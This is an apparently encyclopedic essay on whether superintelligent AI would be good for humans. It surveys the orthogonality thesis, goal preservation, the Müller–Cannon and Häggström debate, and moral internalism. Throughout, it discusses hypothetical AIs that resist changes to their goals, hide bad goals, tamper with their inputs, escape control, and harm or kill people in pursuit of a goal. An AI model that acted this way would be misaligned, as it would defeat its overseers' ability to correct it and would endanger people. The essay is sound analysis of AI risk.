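# Would a Superior Artificial Intelligence Be Good for Us?

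## What the hope claims and who has held it

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. Mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have argued since at least the 1960s about what such a machine would mean for the people who built it. Many people expect it to go well. They think a machine far cleverer than humans would also be wiser and kinder, and would use its abilities for medicine, law, science and other human ends. Others expect it to be indifferent to people, or to destroy them.

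People tend to hold the hopeful view as an expectation, without spelling out an argument for it. Written out, it has four steps:

1. A more capable AI will have good aims.
2. Knowing what is good, it will act on that knowledge.
3. Being good, it will serve humans.
4. The benefits people want require such an AI, because narrower tools could not deliver them.

The first three steps lead from superiority to benefit, and the inference fails if any of them is false. A very capable machine might want something trivial. It might understand what morality requires and be unmoved, as some people are. Or it might be good but conclude that its duties lie mostly elsewhere, perhaps with animals or with minds that do not exist yet. Any of these possibilities would mean that superiority alone gives no reason to expect benefit, though none would prove the machine harmful. The claim about narrower tools is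 separate from these steps. If it is false, everything else in the argument could be true and we still wouldn't need to build the superior machine, since lesser systems could supply the same drugs and proofs.

### Benevolence and usefulness

"AI will be good for us" can mean three different things. It can mean that benevolence (wanting the good of others for its own sake) arises from intelligence itself. It can mean that developers will make AI benevolent, by training or by design. Or it can mean only that AI will be useful, as a calculator is useful without being benevolent.

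In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts a significant chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, but he is hopeful because he thinks people might design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. If nobody tries to do this, or if the attempt fails, he loses his reason for hope, however intelligent the machine is.

These meanings are easy to confuse. A chatbot that answers a worried patient correctly and gently is useful, and its gentleness comes in large part from training. The four-step argument depends on the claim that intelligence produces kindness on its own, and neither fact is evidence for that.

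### Narrow and general, tool and agent

Whether the benefits require a superior machine depends on the alternatives, and three roughly independent distinctions matter here.

AI systems differ in breadth. A narrow system does one task or works in one field, while a general model handles many kinds of task. A narrow system can still be highly skilled. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but does nothing else. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) make the same point about chess programs, which optimise play but have no information about the rest of the world, or even about what the pieces look like.

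Another concerns who acts. A tool returns information or a proposal and leaves every action to a person. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking the actions itself. Crossing this with breadth gives four kinds of system:

- A protein-structure predictor is a narrow tool. It takes a sequence of amino acids and returns a shape, and a chemist decides what to do with it.
- A self-driving car is a narrow agent. It can only drive, but it steers and brakes without waiting for instructions.
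- A chatbot that only answers questions is a general tool.
- A language model with access to a computer and an instruction such as "plan and book my trip" is a general agent.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person approving each step. It differs from agency because the same agent can run with more or less autonomy. A programming agent, for example, may wait for a person's approval before every command or work through the night unattended. Its skills and goal are the same in both cases, but more can go wrong before anyone notices when it works unattended.

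### From Good to Kurzweil

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, is the founding text. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

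Good was the first to promise that one invention would make all the others unnecessary, but his promise depended on the machine being docile. Docility is a kind of obedience, and a machine could be docile without caring about anyone. The argument about machines designing machines concerns only ability, so it does not show that they would be docile. Good had written as early as 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, so he did not think they would have good aims automatically.

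Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he objected that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison is imperfect, since rabbits did not design humans or choose what humans would want, but it challenges the idea that something can be vastly superior to people and remain at their service.

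The inventor Ray Kurzweil avoids the difficulty by expecting people to merge with their machines. Müller and Cannon single him out as the notable optimist about life after the "singularity", the point at which AI passes human intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected the superior intelligence to be largely an extension of humanity, so it would make little sense to ask whether it would serve us. Schwitzgebel's related thought in *Humble Superintelligence* is that the machines might count as humanity's worthy descendants and preserve much of what is worth preserving in it. That may well be a comfort, but it is a different one, because such descendants could flourish without curing anyone now alive.

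### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky was once a committed defender of the strong form of the hope, which holds that intelligence alone would make an AI benevolent. He now argues that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity. He reconstructed his 1997 argument for the hope from memory in a 2008 essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

The argument was that life either has meaning or has none, and if it has none, every outcome has a value of zero. If *p* is the probability that life has meaning, the expected value of any action is *p* times its value in the meaningful case, plus (1 − *p*) times zero. Only the first term can make one action better than another, so people should act as if life has meaning, even without knowing what the meaning is. Humans have argued about that for millennia and are probably not clever enough to settle it, so they should build a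 superintelligence to find out. According to the argument, anyone who objects that it would wipe out humanity is claiming either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right, and if nothing is right, there is no ground for objecting.

The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that the machine wipes out humanity and is wrong to do so. The young Yudkowsky missed it because he assumed, without noticing, that "should" was inherently compelling, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he says his mistake was to equate what human beings mean by "right" with a logic that would compel any mind. If the two are different, a superintelligence could discover exactly what people mean by "right" and still do something else.

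A second essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, describes how Yudkowsky lost this belief. He had been comparing natural selection, human intelligence and a device in a story he was writing, and he saw that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. A machine of this kind has a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes, and a utility function that scores the outcomes. It takes the action that leads to the best score. With a different utility function, the same machine would pursue a different outcome just as skilfully. He concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone to no purpose. Roughly, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose resources, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

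In the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimiser of this kind, and Yudkowsky replied that he did not regard humans as maximisers of expected utility either. The retraction's picture of a swappable utility function therefore shows only that one type of machine can combine great skill with worthless aims. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis extends the claim to intelligence in general. A mind that examines and revises its own goals may be a different case.

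### Agar's rational expectation

The philosopher Nicholas Agar also expects a friendly superintelligence, but for engineering reasons. Bostrom had urged delay until someone solved the "control problem" (how to control what a superintelligence would do). In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) grants that nobody has solved it, but he distinguishes unsolved problems that we can rationally expect to solve from those we can't, and puts the control problem in the first group. For example, the best electric car of 2015 could travel 435 kilometres on one charge, but it was rational to expect a battery that would take a car 600, because designers needed only to continue the kind of work they were doing. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect a time machine to bring back a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous.

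His reason is that agency comes in degrees and will come slowly. Tasks that people find hard, such as chess, have proved easy to program, while tasks they find easy, such as making coffee in a strange kitchen, have proved very hard. Watson, the IBM computer that beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a visit there. Agar argues that the first real agents will therefore be clumsy, which will make their bad goals easy to detect. A cancer-research machine that formed the goal of giving people cancer might begin by recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and programmers would notice and rewrite the code responsible. By the time the agents were sophisticated, they would have had a moral education, and there would be many of them to restrain the occasional rogue. He thinks the remaining risk of extinction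 is low, though not zero, and that the benefits justify it, just as the benefits of exercise justify a small risk of a heart attack while jogging.

This is a serious case for benevolence by training. Its weak spot is the analogy with battery range, which in 2016 had a record of measured improvement that control lacked. Two of the supporting assumptions also look weaker now. Agents built on language models can plan the trip to Christchurch, so the gap between knowledge and agency has narrowed considerably. And such models acquire their behaviour in training, so a programmer cannot find their aims in lines of code and rewrite them. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) raise a further worry about the general idea of correcting AI systems as they arrive, because nobody knows how fast the transition will go, and even a "soft" one might take only ten or twenty years.

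### What the laboratories promise

The most prominent promises now come from the companies that build the models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, and that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects similar statements. In one, Altman says he is confident that OpenAI knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the tasks humans do) and is turning towards superintelligence. In another, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

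These promises don't imply that the geniuses will be kind by nature. Amadori and colleagues also quote OpenAI's announcement of a programme to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment (getting such a system's aims and conduct to match what its makers intend) within four years. The company said it was optimistic but "not guaranteed to succeed". In late 2026 the laboratory heads still take broadly this position. They promise the benefits but treat good conduct as something that engineers have to produce. They would have little reason to employ alignment researchers if they believed that benevolence came with intelligence.

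### What lay people expect

The belief that the laboratory heads do not assert is common among the public, at least in Britain. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine pre-registered studies with nearly 4,000 mostly British participants. In a typical study, people read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in intelligence, then judged how moral the agent was. They rated both Tom and OmegaAI as more moral when the described intelligence was higher. In another study, a breakthrough raised the same agent's intelligence from low to superhuman, and perceived morality rose more for the AI than for the man.

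"Moral" is ambiguous here, since a cleverer machine could plausibly know more about human norms without wanting to do more good. So Myers and Everett separated moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining a judgement) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals were. Ratings of motivation still rose with intelligence. The effect size was 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for the man, where 0.8 counts as large. In the last study, the researchers asked how much a jump in intelligence would change each trait. Participants clearly expected the AI to gain in both, though more in competence (1.25) than in motivation (0.92).

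In that last study, people expected the smarter AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Across the nine studies, greater intelligence sometimes raised perceived danger, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. The main studies compared a brilliant machine with a dim one, so some of the difference may reflect a low opinion of dim machines. Two pilot studies partly address this concern, because they started with an AI as capable as current models and still found that added intelligence raised its perceived morality. Participants may also have assumed that responsible developers stood behind the system. Myers and Everett doubt this, because the stories described only a breakthrough in intelligence, but readers could easily have assumed it without being told. All of these results are self-reports about imaginary AIs, which may not predict how much people would trust a real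 one.

Still, people inferred a machine's goals from a description of only its abilities. Myers and Everett point out that this habit may give roughly correct answers about today's products, whose makers have worked hard on how they behave. They add that if the public credits this good behavior to intelligence, it may see less reason to demand that work.

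## Whether intelligence fixes what a machine wants

The people in Myers and Everett's studies who credited a cleverer machine with better motives were assuming that a machine's aims improve with its ability. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) denies that they have to. Its orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have "more or less any final goal", meaning something it wants for its own sake. So a superintelligent AI could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

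Bostrom uses "intelligence" fairly narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He writes "more or less" to allow for several exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal hardly belongs to a system unless it is connected to how the system makes decisions, and that connection may itself take some intelligence. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and can alter itself, will probably not stay intelligent for long.

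In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, Armstrong admits that it is false taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as a goal that the agent would need twenty years to look up. He also drops the claim that goals and intelligence "freely vary", and claims only that, for more or less any remaining goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal can exist.

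*The Superintelligent Will* notes in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goals may be logically possible but not easy to build. This applies to both good and bad goals. The thesis allows for either a benevolent superintelligence or a paperclip maker, but doesn't guarantee that we would get one or the other.

### Intelligence and rationality

A sufficiently intelligent machine might learn every moral truth and still want exactly what it wanted before. This could happen if the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. A man who believes his house is on fire will stay in his chair if he has no wish to live and nobody else to save.

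Many philosophers reject Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate, so Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if some beliefs can. A machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs, as a craving can override a smoker's belief that he ought to stop. It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Or its workings might be so alien that it contained nothing much like human beliefs and desires, and its builders might be able to give it any goal they chose.

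Any one of these is enough to support a claim about what is possible. The hardest to accept is that a superintelligence would never acquire the relevant beliefs, since it would presumably be better than people at moral philosophy too. An overriding desire is easier to imagine, because people have such desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers give the word. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Pain on a Tuesday hurts him as much as it would anyone, but beforehand he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. If he needs an operation, he may find every clinic that operates on Tuesdays, compare their prices and arrive on time. He makes no mistake about what will happen or how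 to get what he prefers.

Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because he needs only the weaker claim that the man could still be intelligent. Likewise, it may be irrational to care more about paperclips than about people, and there may even be moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and obey. A machine could be less than fully rational in this way and still plan better than everyone it met.

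The example shows that intelligence and full rationality are distinct, but they could still tend to occur together. Someone can accept everything Bostrom says about the man and his Tuesdays and still think that learning to reason well about the world also teaches a mind to reason well about value.

### What better thinking changes

Decision theory makes the separation precise. An agent that follows the expected-utility rule takes whichever action *a* has the highest value of

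EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*), the utility, is how much the agent values that outcome.

Suppose U is the number of paperclips made, and the agent can either buy a new machine or hire a workshop. It thinks the new machine has a 50 per cent chance of making 1,000,000 paperclips and will otherwise make none, so the expected number is 500,000. The workshop will certainly make 400,000, so the agent buys the machine. A better predictor would have learned that the machine's chance of working was only 30 per cent, which lowers its expected output to 300,000, and hired the workshop. An agent that was better at searching might have found another option, such as leasing a competitor's idle factory, that had an 80 per cent chance of making 900,000 paperclips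 and so an expected output of 720,000.

Both improved agents are more intelligent in Bostrom's sense. One has more accurate values of P and the other has a longer list of actions, so both can expect more paperclips. But nothing in the calculation gives either agent a reason to value paperclips less. If U were the number of lives saved, the same improvements would save more lives.

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence of this kind, and they note that AI researchers have traditionally taken the expected-utility rule for granted. Designers supply an objective, and the system gets better at reaching it. They also cite the philosopher O. B. Vassend, who pointed out that the mathematics allows an agent to update its utilities without updating its probabilities, a possibility decision theorists have almost entirely ignored. So the rule shows that better prediction and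 search need not alter a goal, but it leaves open whether goals stay fixed in every mind that learns.

Few real systems have an identifiable utility function. Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true of a machine with a swappable utility function, like the one Yudkowsky described, but neural networks and humans don't work like that. In a language model, the same training shapes both skills and behaviour, so its knowledge and goals may not be clearly separable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, arguing that what an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs. This argument about organisms applies to machines only if they learn under similar pressures.

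### Why an agent would keep its goal

An agent that can rewrite itself could change its goals on purpose. Bostrom thinks it would usually choose not to, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. The mathematician Häggström gives the example of a paperclip-making AI that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal (*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, 2021).

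Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips is deciding whether to switch to saving forests. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make a billion paperclips. If it switches, it expects to make a thousand before it starts saving forests, and a great many forests will survive. It can compare these futures only by the number of paperclips, so it ignores the forests and keeps its goal. After a switch, it would value the forests and approve of its decision, but it does not value them yet, so that later approval does not affect its choice.

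Formal work supports this reasoning for some agent designs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it evaluates changes to itself by its present values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that the outcome depends on the agent's design. An agent that doesn't know it can modify itself may do so by accident. One built to maximise its score at each moment, as in reinforcement learning (where a system learns from rewards), has an incentive to modify itself. An agent keeps its utility function if it accounts for the effects of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function. Even then, the proof doesn't rule out tampering with the data that the utility function receives, so the agent might keep its goal but satisfy it with false information.

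Goal preservation is therefore a feature of certain designs, and an agent does not acquire it just by being intelligent. It protects good goals as well as bad ones. If an agent with this design really cared about people at the start, it would protect that concern as strongly as the paperclip maker protects its goal of making paperclips.

### When changing a goal pays

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may have reason to change its final goals:

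- Other agents can perceive its goals. If nobody trusts it to keep a bargain, it may adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others check that it has done so.
- Other agents have preferences about its goals, and it has reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- One of its goals is about its own goals. It may want to become compassionate, for example.
- Part of its goal costs more to store or process than that part is ever likely to be worth, so it discards it.

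*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how an AI might change its goals to gain someone's trust. Suppose a paperclip-making AI will gain 100 paperclips if a woman called Alice cooperates, and it promises her a reward that will use up 10. Once she has cooperated, giving her the reward would only leave it with fewer paperclips, so it won't. Alice foresees this and refuses, and the AI gets nothing. But if it first rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a heavy loss, and Alice can see the change, she will cooperate. The AI will then end up 90 paperclips ahead, so the change serves its original goal.

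Häggström gives a cruder example. A more powerful AI, which can read the paperclip maker's code, threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, the stronger AI promises to build and maintain a heap of a hundred thousand trillion paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The paperclip maker agrees because it calculates that doing so will lead to more paperclips.

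An agent has to be intelligent enough to see such advantages, so Miller and colleagues treat these changes as counterexamples to a strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. The counterexamples do not refute a weak version, which holds that each combination is possible in some environment.

An agent gains from changing its own goals when it needs others to treat it well and they can at least partly observe those goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it does not need their goodwill, and Miller and colleagues say that the full orthogonality thesis applies to it. At the other extreme, they expect fierce competition among many evenly matched AIs to make the AIs' goals converge on whatever helps them survive, leaving almost nothing of the original goals. Neither situation gives an AI a reason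 to care about people who have nothing to bargain with.

### A bad superintelligence can be possible without being likely

Armstrong argues mainly about what kinds of agent can exist. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designer gives it. AIXI is impossible to build because it would need unlimited computing power. But we can imagine an agent with such powers designing the best real-world machine for its own goal, and it would be strange if there were goals for which it had to fail. For human-level AI, Armstrong points to the wide range of things people have wanted, from sainthood to serial murder, and argues that anyone who could program an AI could give it any of these goals.

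For superhuman AI, he imagines an "oracle" that does nothing but answer questions accurately. An ordinary machine with any goal could ask the oracle which action would best serve that goal. Together, the two would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. So anyone who denies the thesis has to say that nobody could build an oracle.

Armstrong also considers the claim that all superintelligences would converge on a small set of goals. If that were true, a designer with a different goal would fail even if they knew about the convergence and tried everything to avoid it. Armstrong cites an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

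These arguments count strongly against convergence as a law, but they barely affect convergence as a tendency. A determined designer might be able to build a brilliant paperclip maker even if most of the superintelligences actually built turned out well. The word "orthogonal" can obscure this because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated", and a reader may conclude that a machine's intelligence is no guide to its probable goals. Armstrong invites this reading when he says that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on goals. But knowing which goals are possible doesn't tell us which are likely. A pharmacist could put almost anything in a bottle, but to judge whether the medicine is safe, we need to know how pharmacists fill bottles and what tends to go wrong.

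The still bolder inference that a superintelligence will almost certainly lack human-friendly goals, because they are a tiny fraction of possible goals, assumes that developers choose goals at random. Developers actually try to instill a narrow range of goals, with methods that may or may not work. Armstrong himself says that the orthogonality thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis in the same modest way.

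Bostrom's one claim about likelihood is that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The orthogonality thesis doesn't support this claim, because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The claim was natural when people expected to program an AI's goal directly. Developers now train language models on large amounts of human writing, so it is no longer obvious that an AI devoted to calculating pi would be easier to build.

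*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives reasons to think that disastrous goals are less likely than many people suppose. We cannot assume that a superintelligence would understand instructions so crudely that it followed a careless one to the letter, and current language models are already much less prone to do so. Systems do sometimes learn goals that turn out to be wrong in new surroundings, as when a simple game-playing system collects keys and ignores the chests they open. But the paper finds no example of a goal nearly as distorted as a catastrophe would require, and adds that any current language model could explain why ignoring the chests is a mistake.

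That last point is weaker than it looks, because the explanation shows only that the model knows what its makers wanted. An agent can know this and still want something else, as Yudkowsky came to see. The same paper grants that bad goals may be hard to detect, partly because an agent could gain by hiding them.

The claim that a superintelligence could have bad aims is enough to refute the hope that it would certainly have good ones. It does not refute the milder hope that a superintelligence would probably have good aims, nor does it show that one would probably be dangerous.

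### Müller and Cannon's objection

The usual argument for danger combines the orthogonality thesis with another premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because they think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal, while in the premise about control it means a greater degree of human intelligence, which includes the ability to examine and revise one's goals. They call this second kind "general intelligence", but "reflective intelligence" is a more convenient name, because a "general" AI system is usually just one that can do many kinds of task.

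If both premises use the same meaning of "intelligence", one of them becomes doubtful. If intelligence includes reflection, it is no longer clear that any amount of it can go with any goal, since a person brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop. If intelligence is purely instrumental, it is hard to see how the machine would escape control. AlphaGo is superhuman in this sense and threatens nobody, because it evaluates only moves on the board.

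Stories about dangerous AI avoid this problem by letting the machine step back from its task. In one by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, a computer whose goal is to play the best possible chess realises that it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply. Müller and Cannon say that this takes more than the intelligence of a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders. It takes that of a general, who keeps asking which objectives matter now and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

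Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. Those who believe such a machine would be dangerous allow it to think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. But they apparently don't allow it to think that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided, that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon see no principled place to draw this line, and argue that a machine capable of the first set of thoughts should be capable of the second.

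They consider repairing the argument by claiming either that no goal is really better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one, or that a machine might see what is right and have no motivation to do it. They regard both claims as large assumptions that believers in the danger would need to state openly and defend.

Müller and Cannon think nobody has yet given a sound argument that superintelligence threatens human existence. But they agree that a powerful instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they allow that a superintelligence might reflect on ethics and conclude that human extinction would be for the best.

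### Häggström's reply

Häggström answers that both premises of the argument need only instrumental intelligence. The paperclip maker reasons about physics, people and even its own goals, all in order to make paperclips. A superintelligence would be able to reflect on its final goals, and sometimes it might. But it would judge them by the goals it already had, so it would rarely change them except under threat or as part of a bargain.

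He also finds an ambiguity in Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts. They ask which thoughts are "accessible" to the machine, which can mean either thoughts it can consider or thoughts it can come to accept. A superintelligence can consider anything that a human can, including whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to accept that it is. One thought on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, and a clever Go machine will reject it. The phrase could instead have a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as more violations of the Ten Commandments. The machine might then agree that the thought is true and kill everyone anyway, because its goal is still to win at Go.

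Müller and Cannon invited criticism of their paper in an online forum thread, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. They wrote there that they interpret the orthogonality thesis as saying that a machine cannot consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A reader replied that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. The reader was right about the thesis, because Bostrom limits only how intelligence affects an agent's goals, not what the agent can think about.

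Häggström's reply is less secure on whether a final goal could change through reflection alone. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent machine could not rise above its goal of making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but must have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". On that view, no change of goal could count against the thesis, because any change would reveal a goal the machine had all along.

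Häggström concedes that there is "a bit of circularity" here, since he assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what is in dispute. The assumption would fail if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would be compelled to act on. He doubts that such truths exist but gives the idea some probability, so he thinks this possibility reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

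He also offers an explanation for human reflection, which is Müller and Cannon's main evidence. He suggests that people try out different goals because they don't know clearly what they want, and that a machine that did know would have no need to. He may be right about people, but he doesn't show that machines will know what they want. A trained system with muddled goals might behave more like a person than like the paperclip maker.

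At the end of the paper, Häggström pictures every possible goal as a point on a map. A machine that revises its goals traces a path across the map, and the disagreement is about where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but they all end at the same point if there is a moral truth that compels every intelligent mind. There might also be several end points, each surrounded by a region from which every path leads to it. Designers could not then give a machine any goal they liked, but they could try to start it in a region that leads to a good end point. Another possibility is that the paths never settle.

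A contributor to the forum thread gave examples of how reflection could lead to several end points. An egoist and an altruist might both have outlooks that survive any amount of reflection, so greater intelligence would not make them agree. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might both become much cleverer without changing sides, because their loyalties come from history rather than logic. Müller and Cannon replied elsewhere in the thread that they assumed only that the results of reflection would not be random, but predictable results could still be terrible. Another reader suggested that reflective machines might all conclude that humans are evil beings who have enslaved them.

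Müller and Cannon are right that we can't assume a mind able to question its goals would cling to them as a simple optimiser with a fixed goal does. Their charge that the argument for danger is invalid is less convincing. The argument requires only a real chance that a superintelligence beyond our control would have goals that are bad for people, even if some goals are incompatible with reflective intelligence. They give no reason to think that reflection would rule this out.

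Häggström shows that a machine needs a standard to reflect on its goals, and that this standard may be the goal it already has. But a mind with several conflicting or half-formed goals has no single standard for rejecting a change, so his argument does not settle what such a mind would do. Intelligence alone would bring good aims only if every goal that reflection could lead to were good. If some were good and others bad, the result would depend on the goals the machine started with, and its makers have more influence over those than its intelligence does.

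## Whether knowing what is right makes an agent do it

Reflection would always lead to good goals if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) treats this possibility as one of four challenges to the view that a superintelligence could want more or less anything. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examines the argument closely and rejects it. Set out premise by premise, it goes like this:

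1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them (moral realism).
2. It is possible to know these truths.
3. A superintelligence would know them, because it would be better than people at finding out almost anything.
4. Whoever sincerely judges an act to be right is moved to do it (moral internalism).
5. So a superintelligence would act rightly.

This is the strongest philosophical argument that intelligence leads to goodness, because it applies whatever goal the machine starts with. A machine built to make paperclips would learn that its goal was worthless and drop it. But the argument depends on every premise. If there are no moral truths, or no mind can discover them, the machine can't learn what is right. Without the fourth premise, that knowing what is right makes an agent do it, the machine could know every moral truth and carry on making paperclips.

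Häggström restated the argument in 2021 and called the combination of realism, knowability and internalism the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He remarked on how benign the universe would be if all three were true, since the laws of nature would not only allow matter to form intelligent minds but also guarantee that every sufficiently intelligent one worked for the good.

### How many philosophers accept the premises

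Dung takes figures from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true), 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On motivation, 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 44.80 per cent towards externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act right without being at all motivated to do it. The survey had no question on whether moral truths are knowable, but Dung thinks few philosophers now doubt that they are, if any exist.

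An argument that needs several premises is less likely to be sound than its weakest premise is to be true. Suppose we treat the first two shares as probabilities and assume that they are independent. The chance that realism and internalism are both true is then

0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.269

or about 27 per cent.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the share of experts who accept a claim is not the probability that it is true, and the two views are not independent. Based on the shares alone, anywhere from 6.5 to 41.2 per cent of metaethicists could hold both views. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real overlap is probably below 27 per cent.

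Realists have reason to lean that way. If a moral judgement is a belief about a fact, like the belief that a bridge is closed, it is puzzling that it should move someone who doesn't care about the fact. Philosophers who think moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, can explain the motivation easily, because disapproving of something already involves being set against it. But many of them don't believe in the kind of moral facts that realists do. An account of moral judgement that supports one premise therefore tends to make the other less plausible.

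### How strongly a judgement has to move

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with "at least a minimal motivation" to act on it. That motivation may be too weak to make an agent do what is right. Suppose a machine values each paperclip at 1 and avoiding a murder at 10. It will not murder to gain nine paperclips, but it will murder to gain eleven. Its moral judgement motivates it in both cases, so the machine is consistent with internalism but still dangerous to people.

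The conclusion follows only if the moral motivation outweighs every competing aim. Häggström's version therefore requires that moral knowledge compel an agent to act. Many internalists make a much weaker claim and accept that other desires can override the moral one.

Many also accept only *conditional* internalism, which holds that a moral judgement moves people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. On this view, a severely depressed man can know that he ought to phone his mother and have no desire to do it. A superintelligence might not meet the condition either, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be psychologically normal. Dung therefore grants the defenders *strong* internalism for the sake of argument, on which a moral judgement moves everyone who makes it.

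Practical rationality is a more promising condition for the defenders, because Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational agent would be fully moral. If he was right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, machines that improved their own intelligence would also become more moral. Hume's followers reject Kant's claim. The claim that intelligence brings rationality is doubtful too, because the rationality Kant had in mind may already include respect for the moral law. If it does, a machine's skill at physics and planning is no evidence that the machine is rational in Kant's sense. Kant's view still deserves some weight, because philosophers have argued about it for more than two centuries without settling it. If he was right, machines would also be harder to control, since a system that could reject irrational aims might reject the ones its makers had given it.

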